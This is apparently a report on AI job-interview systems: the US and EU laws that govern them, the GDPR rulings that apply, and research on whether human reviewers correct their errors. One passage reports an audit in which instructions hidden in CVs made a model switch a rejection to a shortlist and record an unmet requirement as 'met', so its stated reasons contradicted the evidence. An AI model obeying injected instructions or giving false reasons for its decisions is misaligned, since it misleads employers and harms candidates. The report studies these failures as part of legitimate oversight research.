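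As written, Colorado's 2024 act would have entitled candidates to more information than any of the others. Companies would have had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, unless that was obvious. After a rejection, the employer would have had to give its reasons, let the applicant correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. If the company had rejected Robertson-Yeingst, she would at least have had a right to a reply.

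Colorado's act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" forces developers to express the state's views. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general asked the court on April 24 to pause the case because legislators might replace or amend the act before it took effect. Three days later, the judge agreed and stayed enforcement until a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

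## European rules on human oversight of hiring systems

The European Union's main rules for AI interviewers are also on hold. They are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties mostly apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in recruitment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready.

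Some other parts of the act already apply, as does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted decisions made without human involvement since 2018. In the table, "vendor" means the company that develops the AI interviewer (the act's "provider"), and "employer" means the company that uses it (the act's "deployer").

| Rule | Who must comply | What it means for an AI interview | Status in December 2026 |
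|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Vendor and employer | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Vendor and employer | Don't infer emotions at work | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly the vendor | Tell candidates they are dealing with an AI | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Vendor | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Postponed to December 2027 |
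| AI Act, Article 26 | Employer | Assign capable overseers, keep logs, inform candidates | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Employer | Explain the AI's role in a decision | Not postponed, but of uncertain effect until December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision | Don't make significant decisions by machine alone, with exceptions | Applies |

The postponed high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Vendors such as Talenteria update their products often, sometimes with a new model. Because a new model can change both the questions and the scores, there is a good argument that replacing the model is a significant change, but the regulation does not settle the point.

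### Which AI interviewers are high-risk

The act lists systems intended to evaluate job candidates as high-risk, so an AI interviewer that scores answers is clearly covered. The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of worked examples, includes a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview.

A high-risk hiring system remains high-risk even if a recruiter is added to the process. Another of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool whose risk scores can exclude candidates before anyone reads their files. The Commission treats it as high-risk even though human review is formally part of the process.

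The act is less clear about AI interviewers that only ask questions and pass on the transcript. It exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as scheduling interviews, and a vendor could argue that collecting answers is preparatory too. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* shows. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. An AI interviewer that asks a follow-up question because an answer lacked detail has arguably evaluated the candidate, even if it never records a score.

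The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission's recruitment examples do not include an AI chat interviewer that chooses its own follow-up questions.

### What human oversight would require

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

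The act counts generated content as output, so a follow-up question is an output too, but it is harder to override than a score. A recruiter can change a 3 to a 4 after the interview, but cannot take back the question about whether Leah, the invented candidate who had cancer treatment, had fully recovered. The recruiter would also have to contact Carl again to ask the follow-up question he never got. To control the questions themselves, an employer would need to check them before candidates see them, or be able to reopen an interview. Article 14 does not explicitly require either measure, only that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

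Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not say that somebody must read every interview transcript. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It sets no equivalent check for recruitment, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to require a person to confirm every rejection. An employer that reviews only a sample of interviews could therefore argue that it complies, but whether a sample is enough for a system that rejects people is open to dispute.

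The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to candidates' rights. The employer must also tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system on them, though the article does not require it to say what the system scores.

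Employers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. California requires employers to keep comparable records for four years. Six months may be too short for a candidate who doesn't suspect a problem right away, and a candidate who wants to compare how the system questioned different people would need their logs too.

The AI Act lets EU countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers than its own (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

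### Disclosure and the ban on inferring emotions

Since August 2, 2026, vendors have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, according to the European Commission. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency real world examples*. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* (2026) notes that older products are not exempt from this duty.

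The act allows the notice to come at the first interaction. Anna's introduction at the start of the call in the Philippine experiment would have met this requirement, though it came too late for anyone who needed captions. The notice does not have to say who makes the hiring decision.

The ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025. Clifford Chance's *What does the EU AI Act mean for employers?* (2024) lists it among the act's first rules to take effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices say that the ban also covers candidates during selection and hiring, which the word "workplace" leaves unclear. The guidelines don't bind courts, but a vendor would be taking a large risk by ignoring them.

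The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. A voice interviewer that rates how nervous a candidate sounds would therefore break the ban. A text chat that infers nervousness from the candidate's choice of words would not, although the candidate could still lose the job for seeming nervous. The ban also does not cover inferring lasting traits such as conscientiousness, because they are not emotions, but inferring them would count as profiling.

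### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Lawyers long wondered whether a company could avoid the article by having a person approve whatever the machine recommended.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*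 quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. A rejected candidate can face the same gap when a recruiter relies on a vendor's report.

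The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it protects candidates even if they don't object. TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants who fear rejection cannot refuse freely. Contract necessity is more promising for employers. In their guidelines, Europe's data-protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Rejecting suitable applicants because of an interview score is harder to defend as necessary.

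Even when an exception based on consent or a contract applies, the candidate can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information, as it would if the scoring model marked Leah down for her tiredness.

The Court did not say how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The rejection rate alone is not enough to determine this. If recruiters reject 98 of every 100 candidates with low scores, they may have read all 100 transcripts and agreed with most of the scores, or they may have read none. Whether they had the evidence, time and authority to disagree seems more important.

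It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to interview vendors. SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business, while an interview vendor often processes data on the employer's instructions and using the employer's rubric. In that case, a court might well attribute the decision to the employer instead of the vendor.

### Explaining a rejection

The Court ruled on automated scores again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not.

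The company also could not refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests. A vendor as secretive about its scoring as micro1 would face the same procedure.

This kind of explanation could help Carl, who never mentioned the alert he had added. The employer might tell him that describing the alert would have raised his score to a 4, and he could reply that nobody had asked. But he would not learn from the explanation whether the system would have asked a follow-up question if it had scored his answer differently. The phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" could plausibly cover how the system chose its questions, since that choice affected the score, but the Court has not decided this.

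The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies only to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the employer must explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The research programme AlgoSoc argues that the Article 86 right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. In hiring, that would mainly be where a recruiter really does make the decision.

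Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the July regulation did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A candidate who invoked it today might be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

### The United Kingdom's different starting point

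The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but changed Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the old ones generally prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so an organisation cannot avoid these duties by having someone nominally approve the decision.

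A stricter rule remains for decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health. This is a particular problem for adaptive interviews. Leah's interview might start under the general rule and end under the stricter one because a follow-up question drew out her illness and the scoring model used it. An employer that relies on the general rule would need to keep such information out of the score.

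### Three invented designs

In these invented designs, 1,000 people take the same AI interview in an EU country.

| Design | Who decides | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Automatic cut-off | Software rejects the 700 people below the cut-off score | Clearly applies | High-risk |
| B. Shortlist only | A recruiter sees only the 50 people with the highest scores | Probably applies to the other 950 | High-risk |
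| C. Full review | A recruiter reads every transcript and can reopen any interview | Probably does not apply | High-risk |

Design A is lawful under the GDPR only if the employer can rely on an exception and offers the required safeguards. The AI Act requires that people can override the system but does not ban automatic rejection, so an employer could comply with Article 14 of the Act and still break the GDPR. United Kingdom law would usually allow the same design with safeguards.

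In Design B, the recruiter makes real decisions about the 50 people on the shortlist, but the score alone determines the result for the other 950. The employer could argue that the recruiter was free to look through those 950, much as recruiters in micro1's second experiment could shortlist people without the "pass" label. After SCHUFA, that argument is weak if the recruiter almost never does so, and stronger if the recruiter regularly finds and advances people from further down the list. Nobody knows exactly how much of this review a court would require.

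Design C is the most likely to count as a human decision, but only if the recruiter has enough time. At ten minutes per transcript, 1,000 transcripts take about 167 hours. If the employer allows only one minute each, the work takes about 17 hours, and the recruiter may have little choice but to follow the scores. Reopening an interview also lets the employer add a follow-up question that was missed. The recruiter would need to apply the same rule to every candidate when deciding which interviews to reopen, or those choices could become a new source of unequal questioning.

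A candidate rejected under Design C would probably have no claim under Article 22, but could ask for an explanation under Article 86 once the high-risk rules apply.

### What a vendor must be able to answer

Even a vendor that wants to comply may struggle to show that it does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues turned the act's technical requirements into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026). They developed the checklist with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for systems that use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists.

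The checklist does not cover interviews. The last column of this table applies some of its questions to an adaptive one:

| Question for the vendor, paraphrased | Possible evidence for a CV scorer | What an adaptive interviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test data represent real use? | A varied set of CVs | Whole conversations, which change with the system's own questions |
| Can the logs reconstruct each event? | The CV, model version and score | Every question, and what led the system to ask it |
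| What if the outside model changes? | Scores for the same CVs before and after | Repeated interviews, because the new model may ask different questions |
| Do recruiters know when two scores are too close to separate? | Repeated scoring of each CV | Repeated interviews as well as repeated scoring |

An AI chat interviewer partly creates the transcript it scores, so the transcript can change each time a vendor tests the system, unlike a CV. If the interviewer can probe, rephrase the question or move on after each of 12 answers, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences, before counting differences in wording. Zhao and Wei argue that as recruitment systems take more steps, evaluation has to cover the whole sequence as well as the final output.

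Testing a sample of interviews helps, but it can miss rare failures. If a vendor runs n independent test interviews and finds no unlawful health question, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even if 300 tests produce no unlawful questions, the true rate could still be about 1%. In 40,000 interviews, roughly the number of applicants assigned to Anna, that would mean about 400 unlawful questions. This calculation assumes that the test candidates behave like real ones.

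Documentation is difficult because many vendors build their interviewer on another company's model, but the act makes the vendor responsible for the finished system. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's developer has to give the vendor only fairly general information, and that trade secrets can limit it further. More detailed documentation goes to the authorities. From December 2027, the act will require the vendor and the developer to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the vendor needs. Under the July 2026 regulation, companies that breach this duty can be fined. The official model terms for such agreements are voluntary and had not appeared when the paper came out.

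A vendor could have the language model write down why it chose each question, but the stated reason may not be the real one. The checklist includes a question about whether the vendor has considered that a model's explanations may be unreliable. The logs would also hold whatever candidates disclosed, so a fuller record of Leah's interview would contain more about her illness.

Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested whether the checklist makes recruitment systems fairer or easier to oversee. They list studies in real workplaces as future work.

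### Would the rules push employers back to less consistent interviews?

Employers can reasonably object that these duties apply to AI interviewers while rushed recruiters have no equivalent duties. In the Philippine experiment, Anna followed the interview guide more closely than the recruiters did, and more of its applicants got jobs. If compliance costs lead an employer to drop such a system, candidates may get less consistent interviews. The July 2026 regulation says the act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but it attributes this to late standards and unprepared authorities and does not compare AI with human interviewers.

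Compliance would cost small vendors more per interview. If documenting and testing an AI interviewer costs €200,000, that is €2 per interview for a vendor that runs 100,000 interviews and €100 for one that runs 2,000. A small vendor might leave the market or sell to a larger one. The regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality-management system, which is meant to reduce this problem.

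The Philippine results are a weaker argument against human oversight than against paperwork, because the gains came from a process much like Design C, in which recruiters reviewed every interview and made every decision. The process produced these gains even though waiting for review slowed hiring.

Human interviewers also have to follow discrimination law, but their mistakes usually affect fewer people. A fault in one widely used AI interviewer can affect every applicant at many employers, which is a good reason to require more testing before anyone uses it but does not justify every one of the 488 questions. Regulators could compare the two more fairly by asking vendors to report how consistently their system follows up on equivalent answers, alongside the same measure for the human interviews it would replace.

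## Whether human review corrects errors, and where it can be placed

Laws on automated hiring rely heavily on a person to notice and correct the machine's mistakes. According to the researcher Kyra Wilson in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. That figure doesn't show how long reviewers spend, what they look at or how often they disagree with the machine. The main experiments on such reviewers use CVs or short applicant profiles, so they are only indirect evidence about how people review interview reports.

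### Reviewers who passed the bias on

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what people do with racially biased recommendations. They recruited US adults online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, half of them well paid (such as sales engineer) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was clearly unqualified. Other people had rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. The analysis covers 1,526 rounds by 528 people.

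The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. The moderate bias was as strong as the preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models. For some participants, the moderate bias favoured the other candidates instead.

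These are the results for the well-paid jobs. "Favoured white candidates" means choosing two white candidates and one other, instead of the reverse.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
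| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to fill three places from two white candidates and two others, and so had to pick at least one person from each group. The 90% therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten of the people chosen were white. At that rate, participants chose an average of 1.9 of the two white candidates and 1.1 of the other two. Each white candidate had about a 95% chance of being chosen and each of the others about 55%, although four equally good candidates should each have had a 75% chance.

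The study's design probably made the recommendations unusually influential, because participants had to leave out one of four equally good candidates and the AI's advice was an easy way to break the tie. No single choice was clearly wrong, so the bias appears only when somebody adds up the choices from many rounds, which a recruiter filling one vacancy at a time wouldn't do.

Scepticism about the AI gave limited protection against its bias. Among participants who said its recommendations weren't important to them, severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed choices by 4% on average, compared with 49% for severe bias against the stereotypes. Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

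Taking an implicit association test before screening the CVs, as half the participants did, may have helped a little. The test measures mental associations, here between race and social status, by how quickly people sort words and pictures. Participants who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. Wilson and colleagues describe this as a trend because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seems to have shifted people's choices in general, so it may not have made them any better at resisting the AI.

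Most participants were not recruiters, and nobody's job was at stake. Experienced recruiters might do better, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference in this sample. Whether the reviewer notices the bias may matter more. In an earlier experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave people hiring recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates. People relied on the recommendations less once they noticed the bias, but those with more negative attitudes towards the candidates were more likely to miss it.

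### Professionals who overrode the AI for their own reasons

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, using facts such as education, age, gender, nationality and an interview score. The HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had done well on an arithmetic task.

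A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

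These reviewers often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and the generic AI's bias still affected their choices, so frequent overrides do not necessarily show careful oversight. In follow-up interviews, some reviewers asked for clearer guidance on when to override and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right.

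### Recruiters who made the list fairer

People did improve on the machine at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them or skip them, then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance as

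ratio = (share of available women selected) / (share of available men selected)

A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, where recruiters looked at the list | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from that list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted where recruiters looked at the list | 0.85 |
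| Everyone contacted where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

The rise from 0.71 to 0.85 is good evidence that the recruiters made the selection more balanced, because both figures cover the same 37,070 vacancies. The gap between 0.85 and 0.81 is weaker evidence that looking at the AI's list helped, because recruiters decided when to skip it and the two sets of vacancies may have differed in other ways.

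The ratio doesn't adjust for qualifications, so a figure below 1 is not proof of discrimination. Jobindex also doesn't know who was eventually hired, and Kaya works there. Still, the recruiters had several advantages over the participants in the other two experiments. They didn't see names, photos or genders, they viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, and they weren't limited to the AI's suggestions. Much of the improvement came from candidates they found themselves.

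The equivalent for an AI interview would be a recruiter who can look through the rejected candidates and re-interview some of them. A recruiter who can only approve or reject the names on a shortlist is more like Wilson and colleagues' participants.

### What a reviewer needs

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a human in the loop is "not a uniform safeguard". The paper's own audit of four language models on 210 CVs had no human reviewers, but it shows how a model's output can mislead a reviewer.

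In one test, three required qualifications were removed from a software engineer's CV. One model lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still recommended the candidate every time, so a reviewer who saw only the "shortlist" recommendation would not know anything was missing. A checklist of qualifications would give the reviewer more information, but the models noticed missing requirements only 26% to 87% of the time.

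Written reasons can also mislead. The researchers tried to change the model's decisions through requests from users without the necessary permission and instructions hidden in CVs. In one case the model changed its decision from rejecting a candidate to shortlisting them and marked an unmet requirement as "met", so its reasons matched the new decision but contradicted the CV. A reviewer would have had to open the CV to catch this, and would likewise need to open the transcript to catch such an error in an interview report. Roy and colleagues conclude that reviewers need the original evidence, a clearly defined checking task and the authority to act.

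Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out these needs in more detail and apply them to a hiring example. In the example, software transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100. Poor audio can cause transcription errors and lower the score, especially if English isn't the applicant's first language. Three kinds of people oversee the system:

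- A hiring manager checks individual applicants, with a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. The manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.
- A technician watches for changes in the scores of different groups and can stop the scoring.
- Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and can also stop the scoring.

The reviewers in the example have plenty of authority and information, but they may not have enough time. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad scores may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time to check them. The hiring manager is also responsible for filling jobs quickly, which every careful check makes harder. Writing out the example also showed that two of the overseers might each assume the other was dealing with a problem. The example is only an illustration, and nobody has tested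 whether this arrangement catches more errors.

To review an adaptive interview, the manager would also need to see which follow-ups other candidates got after similar answers, and would need the authority and time to reopen an interview. Otherwise, the manager could overrule the score of Carl, the invented candidate who never mentioned the alert he had added, but would have no evidence for a higher score.

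*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers' training should include cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not harm their careers. An employer could train and test reviewers at the same time by mixing transcripts that contain deliberate scoring errors with the real ones. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 such errors, the employer has a rough idea of how well its human review works.

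### Approving the questions before anyone is interviewed

Human review can start before the first interview, when a person can approve the main questions and set limits on follow-ups. The research interviewer in *Can AI interview?* (2026) can write follow-ups only to main questions that the researchers set in advance, and it receives suggested follow-ups as a guide. In hiring, this early review would let an employment lawyer remove a question about children once instead of looking for it in thousands of transcripts.

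But the model may not follow the instructions a reviewer has approved. The interviewer in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), also a research system, had instructions to ask one question at a time, yet of its turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained more than one. The researchers deliberately used one simple prompt and a model from 2025, so a more carefully built product might do better. Even so, an employer would have to read real or simulated interviews to know whether the model stays within the approved limits.

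A stricter version is to approve every follow-up as well and let the model only choose among them. Someone would then have checked every question before a candidate saw it, although an approved question about a career gap can still be wrong to ask after some answers. The interviewer would also be less able to respond to unusual answers.

This review point is the best one for preventing unequal probing. If the person approving the questions had required the AI to ask "What did you do afterwards?" whenever a candidate described solving a problem, Carl would have had a chance to mention the alert.

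### Editing questions during the interview

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, tried out a system in which a person screens the model's questions before the interviewee hears them. The setting was qualitative research, not hiring. They recruited 17 interviewers, mostly early in their careers, and each led an interview on a topic of their choice. One researcher played the interviewee. Another, acting as co-interviewer, typed the interviewee's answers into GPT-4o, received up to three possible follow-ups, and decided whether and when to ask one. The co-interviewer could edit the wording but was not supposed to add anything of substance.

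The 17 interviewers gave their opinion of the follow-ups first, and only then learned that an AI had written them. They raised five concerns about using such a system:

1. The AI might say something offensive or discriminatory that would be hard to repair. One imagined it telling an immigrant that their accent was unpleasant.
2. Interviewees might feel disrespected if the interviewer kept looking away to check the AI's suggestions.
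3. People who are less comfortable with technology might be at a disadvantage. One interviewer compared this to customer-service bots that help only people who know the right keywords.
4. It might be unclear who is responsible when the AI causes harm.
5. Recording interviews or sending them to an outside AI company might breach privacy or institutional rules.

A minority thought that an AI with good language guidelines might make fewer mistakes than people, especially if somebody could step in.

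These are possible problems, and the study did not count how often they occurred. The researchers also did not measure how many bad questions the co-interviewer stopped, or whether editing improved the interviews. A researcher played every interviewee, so no interviewee had a real stake in the interview.

Some of the concerns would change in a job interview by text chat. A candidate can't see a recruiter's eyes wander, but may notice long pauses. It could be harder to settle who is responsible for a question, because an employer might blame a recruiter who had only a few seconds to approve it. Zhang and colleagues propose giving interviewers a simple choice to approve, hold or skip each suggestion, and recording how they used it, which would at least show who approved what.

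Checking every question would remove much of the saving from automation. If a 20-minute interview has 12 follow-ups and a recruiter needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking takes four minutes per interview. One recruiter could then supervise at most five interviews at once, and only if no two questions needed checking at the same time.

Another option, which takes less staff time, is to hand over to a person only after certain triggers, such as a candidate mentioning an illness, asking for a person or saying that the system has misheard them. After Leah, the invented candidate, explained a career gap by mentioning cancer treatment, the system would pause before sending its next question. A recruiter could then delete "Have you fully recovered?" and ask about the job instead. Carl's interview would not trigger a handover, because a brief answer followed by a change of topic looks normal.

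Live editing can also create differences between candidates' interviews. One recruiter may soften a question that another would leave alone, or turn a neutral question into a hint. Recruiters would need written rules for changing questions, much as the model needs rules for asking them.

### Reading the transcript before a rejection

A recruiter who reads the transcript before rejecting someone can correct several kinds of error. They can see that the model misread an answer or marked Leah down because she was tired. They may also see that Nina, the candidate who asked for an example, received a complete model answer. But the transcript doesn't show how Carl would have answered a question he was never asked.

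But the recruiter has to read the right transcripts. In this invented example, 1,000 people take an AI interview. The system advances 200, 20 of them wrongly, and rejects 800, 40 of them wrongly. The recruiter catches every error in the transcripts they open.

| Transcripts the recruiter reads | Wrongly advanced people caught | Wrongly rejected people caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 who advanced | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
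| 100 who advanced and 100 who didn't, at random | 10 of 20, on average | 5 of 40, on average |
| All 800 who didn't advance | 0 of 20 | 40 of 40 |

If a recruiter reviews only the 200 candidates who advanced, all 40 people who were wrongly rejected stay rejected, yet the recruiter will conclude that the system was wrong about 10% of candidates and that review has fixed the problem. Employers have a reason to review only the candidates who advance, since they will spend more time and money on them.

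Reading every rejected candidate's transcript takes a lot of staff time, so an employer might start with those closest to the cut-off score. If 30 of the 40 wrongly rejected people are among the 100 candidates just below the cut-off, reviewers would find 30 of them by reading those 100 transcripts, compared with about five by reading 100 at random. This works only if errors cluster near the cut-off, and a bad transcription or a misunderstood question can give a strong candidate a very low score.

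Recruiters would probably also benefit from rating some of the answers before seeing the machine's score. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people chose evenly when they had no recommendation. None of these studies tested this order on interview transcripts, and rating first would take longer than checking an existing score.

### A human interview on request

An employer can also let candidates ask for a person before, during or after the AI interview. This is the only review point that uses what the candidate knows. A Deaf candidate knows when the captions don't work, and a candidate with a strong accent may notice that the interviewer keeps responding to things they didn't say. Talking to a person can also produce new evidence, which rereading the interview can't. A human interviewer who asked Carl what happened next would probably hear about the alert.

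However, Carl has no reason to ask for a human interview, because his interview seemed to go smoothly. Candidates who know their rights or are used to negotiating with employers will probably ask more often. Zhang and colleagues' interviewers worried about a similar inequality. Other candidates may fear that a request will count against them. An employer could reduce both problems by offering everyone a human interview in the same words and hiding each candidate's choice from the people who make the decision.

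A human interview also measures candidates differently from an AI interview. Recruiters in the Philippine experiment covered fewer of the guide's topics than the AI interviewer did, and their questions varied more. If the human interviewer uses the same main questions and rubric, the results will be easier to compare but still not interchangeable.

### Auditing a sample of interviews

Reviewing a random sample can show whether a problem exists without anyone having to read everything. Suppose that 1% of interviews contain a prohibited question, such as one about a candidate's recovery from an illness. The chance that a random sample of n interviews includes at least one of them is

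P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99^n

For n = 299, this is 1 − 0.0495, or about 95%. With 100 interviews it is only 63%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every prohibited question. If they catch only 80%, as in the earlier example of 16 out of 20 planted errors, they would detect a problem in 0.8% of interviews, and the sample would have to grow to 373 interviews.

Finding one such question also doesn't help most of the people affected. The sample of 299 would include about three of them, and the employer would still have to find the rest.

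A targeted sample can be much smaller. Suppose 5% of candidates mention an illness or a child, and the interviewer asks a prohibited question in one in five of those interviews and in no others. The overall rate is again 1%. If the employer searches for those mentions and samples only interviews that contain them, 14 interviews are enough for a 95% chance of including a prohibited question, because 1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96. The search may miss mentions in unexpected words, so a random sample is still useful as a check.

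Audits are the best way to find patterns that no single transcript shows. An auditor can compare how many follow-ups different groups received after answers of similar quality, and how often a follow-up led to a higher score. A random sample of 299 candidates would include only about 15 people from a group that makes up 5% of candidates, which may be too few, so the auditor should deliberately include more people from small groups.

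Overall averages can hide differences between jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results showed a disparity. The study examined screening algorithms, not interviews, but an auditor of interviews should also examine each position separately.

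Such audits need personal data that employers may prefer not to hold. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from considering it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. An employer could collect the data separately and give it to auditors but not to reviewers.

### Cost, delay and the errors that reviewers add

The next table compares the six review points for 1,000 interviews. The hours are hypothetical, calculated from plausible figures: 20 minutes per interview, 10 minutes to read a transcript, 800 rejections, and 5% of candidates who trigger a hand-over or ask for a person.

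| Review point | Can catch | Usually misses | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving questions and limits on probing | Unlawful main questions, missing rules on follow-ups | Follow-ups that break the rules | A few days, however many interviews follow |
| Editing live | Bad questions before the candidate sees them | Unequal probing across interviews | 67 hours to check 12 follow-ups in each |
| Handing over on a trigger | Trouble that the trigger recognises | Interviews that seem normal | 17 hours |
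| Reading transcripts before rejection | Misread answers, improper reasons for a score | Answers to questions nobody asked | 133 hours |
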